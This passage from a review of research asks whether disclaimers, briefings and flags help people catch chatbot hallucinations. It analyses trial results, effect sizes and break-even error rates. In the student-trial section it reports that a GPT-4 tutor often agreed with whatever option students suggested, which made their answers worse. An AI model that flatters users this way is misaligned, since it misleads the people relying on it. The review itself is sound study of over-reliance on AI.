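The tag lowered ratings of both kinds of hallucination without lowering those of true answers. Nahar and colleagues conclude that this should ease worries about blind scepticism. But the effect was small, and warned readers still accepted almost half of the minor hallucinations. The share of minor hallucinations that people recognised as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%. Choosing ratings at random would have produced 40%, because two of the five ratings counted as correct.

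The share of major hallucinations that people recognised rose from 48% to 57%. About half of that rise corresponds to a fall in "unsure" ratings, and the other half to a fall in acceptance.

Averaged over the two kinds of hallucination, readers were slightly better at telling true from false with the tag than without it (d′ of 0.99 against 0.88) and slightly more cautious (c of −0.09 against −0.15). By the break-even rule, a notice that cuts acceptance of false answers by 4.4 points and of true ones by 0.4 is worthwhile once about 8% of answers are wrong. On the October voting questions, where 13.9% were wrong, it would prevent 0.6 errors per 100 answers and cause 0.3.

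That threshold depends heavily on the 0.4-point difference on true answers, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The trial could also have missed a loss of one or two points, which would raise the threshold to 18% or 31%, respectively.

The trial may have exaggerated the effect because two-thirds of the answers were false, so a suspicious reader was usually right. The participants also had to rate every answer for accuracy, which chatbot users don't do, and this may have exaggerated the effect too. On the other hand, the trial may have hidden part of the effect, because Nahar and colleagues told everyone that the texts were machine-written and could include hallucinations. If participants learned this before they started, the group without the tag had also been warned.

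The results for minor hallucinations are probably the better guide to current models, whose errors on easy questions are often a single wrong detail. But Nahar and colleagues asked a model to fabricate details, and those may be easier or harder to notice than errors a model makes on its own.

The tag also had little effect on how people responded to false answers. Dislikes rose from 25% to 30% for minor hallucinations and from 44% to 52% for major ones, but likes and shares did not change significantly. Participants shared 13% of minor hallucinations without the tag and 12% with it.

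### Following a model's advice

Rating an answer's accuracy is different from acting on it. Bo and colleagues, who devised the appropriate reliance ratio, tested whether a disclaimer changed how people used advice from the model GPT-4o. Each of the 400 American participants answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and made two estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered each question alone, then again after reading the advice, and earned a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

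Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer with two other interventions and a control group that read plain advice. The disclaimer was a sentence at the end of the advice that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the model might not know the full context. The second intervention highlighted in red or pink the words the model had assigned a low probability. The third gave advice that argued for one of the options without naming it.

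The table gives the results for law questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice, with d′ and c calculated from the first two columns.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Appropriate reliance ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
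| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

People who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often than the control group and right advice slightly more often. They were much better at telling right advice from wrong (a higher d′) and about as inclined to accept advice overall. On these figures, the notice would be worthwhile at any error rate, since it didn't make people less likely to follow right advice.

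Highlighting mostly made people more reluctant to follow advice. They followed both wrong and correct advice less often, so the response criterion (c) changed far more than sensitivity (d′). Leaving the answer implicit changed both measures somewhat.

The disclaimer's apparent success rests on little data. Participants were wrong at first on 64% of the law questions, and half the advice was right, so each group's figure for right advice comes from about 65 answers and its figure for wrong advice from about 110. With samples this small, the 95% interval for the rise in d′ runs from about −0.1 to 1.0, so the disclaimer might have had no effect on judgement or a very large one.

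The statistical tests were also lenient. The improvement in the appropriate reliance ratio had a p-value of .04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about 4% of the time. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. With three interventions, a simple correction would require a p-value below .017. The tests also appear to be one-sided, because the published p-value is .5 for a comparison in which both groups had the same rate. With a two-sided test, the disclaimer's p-value would be about .08.

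The disclaimer did not significantly change final scores either, nor did any other intervention. Across all the groups, correct answers to the law questions rose from 36% before the model's advice to 46% after it. Participants would have reached 62% if they had always sided with whichever answer was right, their own or the model's.

The same disclaimer had a different effect on the jar estimates. Participants could move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues used three cutoffs for what counted as following it. Each cell below gives the result for plain advice, then for advice with the disclaimer.

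| What counts as following | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any noticeable move towards the advice | 91%, 91% | 85%, 78% | 0.30, 0.57 | −1.19, −1.06 |
| Moving more than halfway | 80%, 74% | 61%, 53% | 0.56, 0.57 | −0.56, −0.36 |
| Adopting the advice almost completely | 47%, 39% | 32%, 21% | 0.39, 0.53 | 0.27, 0.54 |

At every cutoff, the disclaimer made people more reluctant to follow advice. At the middle cutoff this was its only effect, since d′ stayed the same. At the other two d′ rose, but the appropriate reliance ratio did not improve significantly at any cutoff. By the break-even rule, the results at the two stricter cutoffs would justify the disclaimer only if more than about 42% of the advice were wrong. About half the advice in the trial was wrong, far more than people would encounter in ordinary use.

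Highlighting again reduced how often people almost completely adopted right advice, from 47% to 30%. Leaving the answer implicit, so that participants had to finish the model's calculation themselves, did the most harm on this task. The share who moved at all towards right advice fell from 91% to 67%. At the middle cutoff, these participants followed right and wrong advice equally often, so their d′ was zero.

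### Trials with students

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues) tested a disclaimer on real coursework in spring 2024. The research team overlaps with the one behind the law-test trial. In a database course at a Canadian university, 199 students completed an assignment for bonus marks with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a caution about its limitations and a request to check its accuracy. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer after talking to the tutor.

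The tutor did badly on this question. One of the options was "None of these", and students tended to ask whether a particular option was correct. The model often agreed with whatever they suggested, so the conversations made their answers worse. Students who saw no caution lost an average of 0.14 marks out of 1, compared with 0.05 for students who saw the caution (p = .06). The cautioned students also changed fewer parts of their answers (1.04 compared with 1.26), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

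The only significant difference was that students given the caution wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22 in the other group. Bo, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the caution may have led students to explain their questions more fully.

The results are not enough to support the paper's recommendation of disclaimers as an easy way to reduce over-reliance. The tutor was mostly misleading, so anything that made students ignore it, including blanket distrust, would have protected their marks. The trial did not measure whether warned students also rejected good help.

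The two groups may also have received different help. The researchers added the caution by changing the tutor's instructions, which can alter the rest of a model's reply. In the law-test trial, by contrast, the advice was identical apart from the added sentence.

The trial whose warning most closely matched ChatGPT's actual notice found no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three patient descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one diagnosis, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. In half of the conditions, the feedback came with a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students could then change their answers.

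Participants changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it, an odds ratio of 1.09 (95% interval 0.46 to 2.59). Given that interval, the notice might have cut the share of changed diagnoses to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. "No measurable effect" therefore describes the result more fairly than "fail", the word in the paper's title.

Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, so neither choice was plainly wrong and the chatbot's advice was not a hallucination. A student who resisted the advice was not necessarily showing better judgement. The trial can show whether a notice makes people less willing to follow a chatbot, but not whether it helps them spot false answers.

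Kıyak and colleagues attribute the result to a floor effect, arguing that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credit that a warning could not lower it much further. They point out that the average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. The comparison is loose because the students had only two diagnoses to choose from. Each student could only adopt the advice completely or ignore it, so the weight of advice is the share of diagnoses that changed. In the earlier research, people could often move part of the way toward the advice.

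Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059). If that difference is real, the notice encouraged students to defend their decisions without changing them.

### Ratings of trust

Other researchers have studied trust in chatbots generally, rather than judgements of particular answers. Metzger, Miller and colleagues (*Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, 2024) compared the persuasive power of disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations with that of an authoritative style in a user study.

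Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that tested a disclaimer among other measures. In that experiment, a warning about AI as a source raised general scepticism but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used the standard disclaimer as its baseline. In the study, 500 American adults read five health conversations with answers from GPT-5.2. One group saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window. Before reading the conversations, the others also read cards that described particular risks and gave examples.

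Trust averaged 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5 among people who saw only the notice and 2.73 among those who also read the cards. People who saw only the notice rated their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot at 3.97 on average, and the cards did not raise it. Every group saw the notice, so the trial can't show the notice's own effect. It does show that many people who have just seen the standard notice still trust the chatbot enough for a stronger warning to lower that trust.

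### Comparing the results

The four trials that measured judgements or choices appear below. Each entry lists the result for people who saw no notice, then the result for people who did.

| Trial | Task | False or misleading answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, 419 people | Rating general-knowledge answers | Accepted 38.7%, 34.2% | Accepted 72.5%, 72.1% |
| Bo and colleagues, about 200 people in the two groups compared | Law-test questions | Followed 56%, 44% | Followed 66%, 71% |
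| The same people | Jar estimates, moving more than halfway | Followed 61%, 53% | Followed 80%, 74% |
| Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 199 students | Database question with a misleading tutor | Marks lost 0.14, 0.05 | Not measured |
| Kıyak and colleagues, 186 students | Ambiguous diagnoses | Changed diagnosis 15.3%, 15.9% | No plainly true advice |

Acceptance of wrong answers fell in every trial where some answers were clearly wrong. Results for right answers varied more, from a gain of five points to a loss of six. Only the medical trial showed no sign of an effect. The trials differed in size, task, and the wording and placement of the notice, any of which could explain the different results.

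### Placement and wording

The placement of the disclaimer does not explain why some trials found an effect and one didn't. Nahar and colleagues attached it to each answer, the law-test advice ended with it, and the medical students saw it displayed prominently. All the participants were more likely to notice it than someone using a chatbot with a line of small text under the input box, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect in ordinary use.

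*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared disclaimer placements directly, but the evidence is weak. Fifty-two respondents read short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.23 for small text, 3.40 for bold text and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not significant.

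People who had seen no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12. Respondents evidently can't report how much a notice affected them, so these ratings are weak evidence about placement. Todkar included no false paragraphs. Some respondents commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest and aware of its limits, so a notice can also raise trust.

Wording may matter, although the trials offer little evidence that it does. Respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly and preferred language that told them to "double-check for accuracy" or "verify results". Most already knew that AI makes errors and didn't want constant reminders. But people may not act on the phrases they prefer.

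The notice that worked in the law-test trial told people to verify the advice, but so did the notice that had no effect on medical students, which ended with "Check important info". Nahar and colleagues' tag contained no instruction, yet it lowered belief in false answers. Bo and colleagues provide the best evidence against wording as the main explanation, because their participants saw the same sentence on both tasks. It seemed to improve their judgement on the law questions and mostly made them more reluctant on the jar estimates.

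### The task and the room for change

The type of task is a more promising explanation. A law-test question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a suspicious reader can check the model's reasoning against the text. Bo and colleagues chose such questions for that reason. Participants who doubted an estimate of the number of beans in a jar could only compare it with their own guess, and participants' first guesses were off by 46% on average.

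This matches the eyewitness studies, in which a late warning helped people who could check an account against their own memory. The medical cases were an extreme example of the opposite, because the students had no error to find.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it properly. The law task had only two questions, and a peculiarity of either one could have produced the gain. Nahar and colleagues' results offer limited support. Major hallucinations should be easier for readers to recognise than minor ones, and the tag lowered ratings of major hallucinations by more (0.26 points, compared with 0.16). But it reduced acceptance of both kinds by almost the same amount.

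The floor effect that Kıyak and colleagues propose may also have contributed. Medical students changed only about 15% of their diagnoses without a notice, while the law-test control group followed 56% of wrong advice, which left much more room for a reduction. But a 15% rate could still have fallen. The database students also distrusted chatbots, rating their trust in a chatbot's responses at 3.15 out of 7 before they began, yet the caution still seemed to reduce the harm from the misleading tutor.

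Familiarity with the disclaimer could also limit its measured effect. Anyone who has used ChatGPT has already seen its disclaimer, so some people in the control groups had already been warned. About half of the participants in the law-test trial used AI chatbots at least weekly, and 31% of Nahar and colleagues' participants used them several times a week or more. Many of these people may have learned nothing new from the notice in the experiment. The effect could be even smaller now that more people use chatbots.

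### The size of the trials

Chance may explain more of the disagreement than any of these differences. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, a disclaimer lowered the acceptance of false answers from 38.7% to 34.2%. An 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size requires about 1,800 judgements of false answers in each group, and more if one person's judgements tend to be similar. Nahar and colleagues collected about 2,500 per group, while the medical trial had roughly 280 diagnoses per group and the law-test trial about 110 cases of wrong advice.

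A drop of four or five points is consistent with every result in the table. The interval in the medical trial includes a fall from 15.3% to 11%. The 12-point drop on the law questions could be an overestimate, because a small trial is more likely to produce a significant result when chance has exaggerated the effect. If so, the trials differ mainly in how precisely they measured the same small effect.

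The disclaimer's effect on acceptance of true answers is harder to establish, and it matters more for a chatbot that is usually right. If 5% of answers are wrong, a quarter-point drop in acceptance of true answers is enough to cancel a 4.4-point drop in acceptance of false ones. Detecting a drop of even one point, from 72% to 71%, would take about 32,000 judgements of true answers in each group, compared with the roughly 1,250 that Nahar and colleagues had.

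## Briefings and training about model errors

A briefing can go further than a one-line notice by explaining why language models invent facts, listing the requests that tend to produce errors, or letting people practise on real mistakes. Researchers have tried such briefings on online volunteers, management consultants and doctors. Fuller explanations have usually lowered people's trust in AI, but people who trust AI less have often still accepted its wrong answers.

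### Explaining why models invent facts

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 American adults. In the first, 603 people read an article, spent a minute on a word puzzle and then answered questions. A control group read about a retiring radio host. Everyone else read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the case and the researchers edited it. Some people saw it attributed to ChatGPT and others to an invented human author, but the attribution made no significant difference to its influence.

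Three of the groups that saw ChatGPT's name also read something else:

- a 174-word passage, before the article, explaining that AI reflects the biases in its training data and can state falsehoods because it can't tell accurate from inaccurate content
- a 169-word passage, also before the article, praising AI's access to human knowledge and its safeguards
- ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes, after the article

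The first passage was an inoculation that explained why the source was unreliable, whereas most inoculations teach people to recognise misleading techniques.

Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as the claim that lower taxes on corporations and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. They also answered eight questions about their trust in AI-generated information. Both scales ran from 0 to 10.

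In the second experiment, 620 people read a new article built around seven misleading arguments, some with invented evidence. One argument credited a Professor Michael Roberts with showing that tax incentives for technology start-ups had increased innovation and patent filings by 30%. The professor, his research and the conference where he supposedly presented it were all fictitious. One group read the warning, now 301 words long, which said that AI tools invent statistics, quotes and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts. After the article, another group instead read a 77-word debunking, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. It also summarised the main criticisms of the theory. A third group read both the warning and the debunking.

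The table shows each group's fall, in standard deviations, relative to people who read only the article attributed to ChatGPT. Spearing and colleagues published the 0.25 and 0.36. The other figures are calculated from their test statistics, assuming the groups were equal in size.

| Added to the article | Fall in trust in AI | Fall in agreement with the article | Share of the article's influence removed |
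|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (experiment 1) | Not significant | 0.07, not significant | 10% |
| 174-word passage (experiment 1) | 0.43 | 0.07, not significant | 11% |
| 301-word passage (experiment 2) | 0.38 | 0.25, not significant | 30% |
| Debunking (experiment 2) | Not significant | 0.36 | 43% |
| 301-word passage and debunking (experiment 2) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 76% |

Both warning passages lowered trust in AI, but neither significantly lowered agreement with the article. The disclaimer and the passage praising AI had no significant effect on trust or agreement. Debunking reduced the article's influence, but only people who read both the long passage and the debunking were statistically indistinguishable from the control group. The experiment was too small to rule out that about a quarter of the article's influence remained in these readers.

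Each group had about 100 people. An experiment that size has less than a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25, so the passage's result in the second experiment (p = .071) is only weak evidence that the passage failed.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the passage became useful when the debunking backed it up. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the passage helped a little with or without the debunking. It lowered agreement by 0.25 on its own and by a further 0.28 among people who read the debunking, though only the second reduction was statistically significant (p = .047). Its effect in the first experiment was much smaller, so even a small benefit is uncertain.

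A briefing can't do the work of debunking, however, because nobody can debunk a chatbot's answer until somebody has found the error.

Everyone who read a warning passage then read a misleading article, so the experiments can't show whether a fall in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations would also have made people reject accurate AI-written text.

### Why lower trust didn't change people's conclusions

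Spearing and colleagues think readers who doubted ChatGPT didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in its arguments. They had chosen trickle-down economics as the topic because people in pilot tests had heard of it but didn't know much about it. If they are right, a warning about the source helps most when people know a moderate amount, because novices can't find the error even when they suspect one, and experts reject it without being warned. This could explain why discrediting a source worked better for Ecker and colleagues, whose invented stories were often about everyday situations that most people could reason about.

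They also suggest that participants may have felt sure they would notice any misinformation and so assumed the warning was meant for other people.

The choice of topic limits what the result can show about hallucinations. Whether tax cuts for the rich benefit society is a contested political question, and people have many reasons for their views on it. A reader could correctly decide that Professor Roberts didn't exist and still agree that lower taxes help the economy. That reader would count as relying on misinformation, even though the warning had worked. Even the debunking included a concession that some people support the theory.

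A wrong registration deadline or drug dose is different, because one correct source is enough to disprove it and a person who doubts the figure knows what to look up. The participants also read a finished article rather than using a chatbot. The experiments are therefore better evidence about AI-written propaganda than about everyday factual errors.

### Meeting errors at first hand

Spearing and colleagues proposed that a warning might work better if people experienced AI making mistakes. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* tested a version of this with 400 people. Some read a neutral article, and the rest read a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before reading the misleading article, one group read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and another read the same explanation and also completed an educational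 activity.

Both versions reduced trust in AI and the article's influence on people's beliefs about sunscreen. The activity made both effects larger, but neither version removed the article's influence entirely. The explanation alone worked here, unlike in the two economics experiments, possibly because the sunscreen claim is more factual and probably less tied to people's politics. As before, nobody read an accurate AI-generated article after the warning, so the activity's extra benefit could have come from stronger distrust of everything AI writes.

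*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what people learn from watching a system fail. In the study, 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool got one, three or five of them wrong, and the errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

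The average bid for a try with the tool was 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids fell by less than the errors warranted. If the tool kept failing at the rate people had seen, a try would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, which is 20 cents less, but the average bid fell by only six cents. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some of their bids probably reflected doubts about their own skill.

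The average bid did not differ significantly depending on whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams. A briefing of a few striking failures may therefore make people use a chatbot somewhat less without teaching them when to avoid it. Anthis and colleagues also cite research in which people who had seen a system perform one task often failed to predict how it would do on another. For example, a consultant who has seen a chatbot miscount the letters in a word has learned little about whether it can summarise a contract.

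### Describing where a system fails

A briefing can teach people about machine learning, the technique of training computer programs on examples, or describe the particular system they will use. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied general lessons about machine learning for people without technical knowledge. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people which kinds of items one system tended to get wrong.

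Researchers recruited 225 people online for one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's answer to each of the 30 items and were told it was 90% accurate overall. A third group saw the same answers plus a short description whenever an item belonged to one of two categories that the AI often got wrong, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers had scripted the AI's answers to be right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in the first weak category and one of the five in the second.

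In the review and bird tasks, people who saw the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, while people who saw only the AI's answers were not. But people who saw the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than those who saw only the AI's answers. In the satellite task, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, and neither form of help changed that.

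The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak categories, the one with two similar woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answer without a description did worse on these birds than people working alone, and adding the description closed that gap.

Descriptions did not help with reviews, where the AI did badly on very short texts and on texts with more than three exclamation marks. This is surprising because every review was either genuine or fake, so anyone told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have given the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Across the ten reviews in the weak categories, reversing the AI's answers would have scored seven, and following them would have scored three. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the AI was probably wrong but weren't sure whether to overrule it. The woodpecker description was easier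 to use because it named the two birds that the AI confused, and people could look at the picture again.

Most of the gain came from the ordinary items, where people with descriptions tended to follow the AI more. Knowing where it was weak may have reassured them about the rest. Following it more was right here because the AI was correct on 95% of those items, but it would be a mistake if a briefing left out a common type of error.

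People's ratings of how much they trusted the AI did not change. Spearing and colleagues found the reverse, with trust falling clearly while people's conclusions changed little. A company that evaluates a briefing by asking staff how much they trust the chatbot could therefore misjudge either kind of briefing.

The experiment is limited evidence about briefings. After exclusions, each group had about 23 people. The systems classified items rather than writing answers. The descriptions also appeared beside the items they concerned, whereas people who had been briefed would have to remember them and recognise risky items unaided.

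### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A half-page explanation might be too short. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* enrolled 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references. Half the doctors received sound suggestions for every case, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six.

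Doctors given sound suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given some flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, its trained doctors must have been right on about 62% of the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, a journal summary of the trial, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed suggestions was probably larger.

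The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't remove the problem. It can't show whether training reduced it, because every doctor had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 14 points are the difference between doctors given good advice and doctors given partly wrong advice. Some of that difference would appear even if doctors ignored every error, because they would still miss the help that correct advice gives. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also enrolled only people with AI training.

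Medical students similarly could tell that AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed.

Understanding how a system works may not stop people from accepting its errors, even when it reports low confidence. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), an online study of advice from machine learning systems, found that people followed incorrect recommendations even when they could usually do the task alone, could see the system's very low confidence and had the expertise to understand what that meant. They still rejected incorrect recommendations more often than correct ones.

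### A lesson that may have backfired

The strongest sign that a briefing can do harm comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some of them a creative task that suited GPT-4, such as inventing a new shoe and planning its launch. The others advised a fictitious company on questions such as which of its three brands to invest in, using interview notes and a spreadsheet. The researchers designed this second task so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. On each task, one group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training.

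The training included the kind of warning many organisations give their staff. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) reports that trainers told consultants assigned the business problem about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem solving, showed them an example of it failing at reasoning, and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such tasks. But the trainers also taught them how to get the most out of GPT-4, and the session ended with practice on a task the consultants had just completed alone.

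Of the consultants who worked without AI, 85% solved the business problem. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity* reports that the success rate was 13 percentage points lower among those who used GPT-4 without training and 24 points lower among those who had been trained, which implies rates of about 72% and 61%. Candelon and colleagues wonder whether training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool.

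Training had the opposite result on the creative task. Compared with consultants without GPT-4, those given only GPT-4 performed 38% better, and those also given training performed 42.5% better. If training simply made people rely on GPT-4 more, it would have helped where the model was good and hurt where it was bad. On the creative task, people who changed GPT-4's draft more tended to get lower marks, so relying on it more would have helped. If this explanation is right, the prompting advice outweighed the caution, and the response bias shifted towards acceptance.

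The evidence that the training backfired is weaker than the 11-point gap suggests. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 126 people, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The published analysis adjusted for differences between the consultants, which may strengthen the result. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the prompting lesson, because the same people received both.

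The consultants had good reason to be careful because their results counted towards their bonuses, and 85% of their colleagues working without AI found the right answer. Many who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer said afterwards that its reasoning had been very convincing. The same session might have a different effect now, because current models are much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, and a warning about a type of task becomes misleading once a newer model can do it.

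### What effect sizes of 0.17 to 0.43 mean

*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), a review of the research published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, gives a more favourable picture. It reports that corrective information given in advance lowers the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. This information includes brief explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that it makes errors, and prompts to think about accuracy.

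The figures come from a report by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research consortium based in Switzerland. Valenzuela is its chief science officer and Herasimenka is one of its consulting scientists. The report draws on 60 estimates from 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. The range for corrective information probably comes from fewer trials, because the report also covers labels and the persuasiveness of AI-generated text and images.

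The effect in the second economics experiment (0.25) falls inside this range, although it wasn't significant. The effect in the first (0.07) falls below it. The review and the two experiments differ mostly in how strongly they support a small effect.

If people accept 50% of a chatbot's false answers, a fall of 0.17 standard deviations would reduce that to 43%, and a fall of 0.43 would reduce it to 33%, based on the normal curve from signal detection theory. This range does not cover changes in belief in true information. If a briefing only made people more distrustful, they would also accept fewer true answers, for example 75% or 66% instead of 80%. By the break-even rule, the briefing would then be worthwhile only if more than about 43% to 46% of answers were false.

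Valenzuela and Herasimenka argue that modest effects add up to a substantial benefit across hundreds of millions of users. Any loss of belief in true answers would add up in the same way. Reaching that many people makes a briefing more valuable if it improves judgement, but it is not evidence that the briefing does.

### What a briefing should contain

The evidence favours describing a model's errors over explaining the technology. Staff who know that a model often invents case citations have a reason to check the citations, whereas knowing that it predicts likely words gives them reason to doubt every answer. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that a description be actionable, simple and limited to common or serious errors. Their results suggest that being actionable matters most, since people who learned only that an AI was usually wrong about a type of review made no better use of its answers.

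For a law firm, an actionable briefing might tell staff to look up every case in an official database before citing it, and to compare every quotation with the judgement. Each instruction tells staff where to check for a particular type of error. This matters most for staff who couldn't spot the error from their own knowledge, as Spearing and colleagues think was true of their readers.

The briefing should also say what the chatbot does well. If the firm has found that the chatbot rarely makes mistakes when rewriting letters in plainer language, staff should know they can check those letters more lightly. Cabrera and colleagues' participants seem to have benefited from this kind of reassurance. But the firm has to base this reassurance on its own tests, because people are likely to relax about any error the briefing doesn't mention.

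Practice probably helps, although the sunscreen study is the only direct evidence that adding it to an explanation about AI works better than the explanation alone. The examples should come from the work that staff actually do, since people generalise poorly from one task to another. They should also include correct answers, because staff who see only failures get no practice in telling a good answer from a bad one. At a realistic error rate of 5%, an exercise with 20 answers would contain a single mistake, but an exercise in which half the answers are wrong could make the chatbot seem worse than it is. One solution is to include extra errors and tell staff the real rate. Two of the researchers in the consultants' study, Kellogg and Dell'Acqua, recommend giving workers time to find out where AI works well and where it doesn't, with feedback on their performance.

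Until a study tests the two parts of the consultants' training separately, organisations should be cautious about combining a warning with a lesson in prompting, because a session that leaves people feeling skilled may cancel the effect of the warning. If an organisation has to teach both, it could have staff practise on a task where the chatbot's first answer is persuasive but wrong, then reveal the error.

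Organisations also need to repeat briefings, because the effects of a lesson can fade within weeks. The repeat should explain what to look for, not just warn of the danger. They should revise the briefing whenever they change models. Otherwise staff may keep checking answers that the new model gets right and miss the new kinds of error it makes.

An organisation can test a briefing before giving it to everyone by briefing half of a group of staff and asking the whole group to judge the same mixture of correct and incorrect chatbot answers. If the briefing cuts acceptance of false answers from 50% to 40%, about 390 judgements of false answers in each half would usually be enough to detect the change. That is roughly 40 people judging ten false answers each, though the test would need somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Detecting a drop in acceptance of true answers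 from 80% to 78% would take about 6,500 judgements in each half. Most organisations could therefore find out whether a briefing protects staff from false answers, but few could rule out a small drop in acceptance of true ones.

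## Warnings attached to particular answers

A flag on a particular answer, unlike a disclaimer or a briefing, can show people which answers to doubt if the model or a separate program can estimate which are likely to be false. The flag might be a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a confidence score, a coloured highlight or a fact-check.

### How a flag changes the odds

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them false. A detector flags 80 of the false answers, a hit rate of 80%, and 90 of the 900 true ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Of the 170 flagged answers, 80 are false, or 47%. Of the 830 unflagged answers, 20 are false, or 2.4%.

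In general, if *e* is the share of answers that are false, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

chance of being false with a flag = *e* × *h* / [*e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

chance of being false without a flag = *e* × (1 − *h*) / [*e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*)]

A disclaimer appears with every answer, true or false, so seeing it doesn't change the chance that a particular answer is false. Seeing a flag doesn't change that chance either if the flag appears equally often on true and false answers.

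| Warning, when 10% of answers are false | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flagged answers that are false | Unflagged answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on every answer | 100% | 100% | 10% | – |
| Flag placed at random | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Weak flag | 43% | 10% | 32% | 6.6% |
| Good flag | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |

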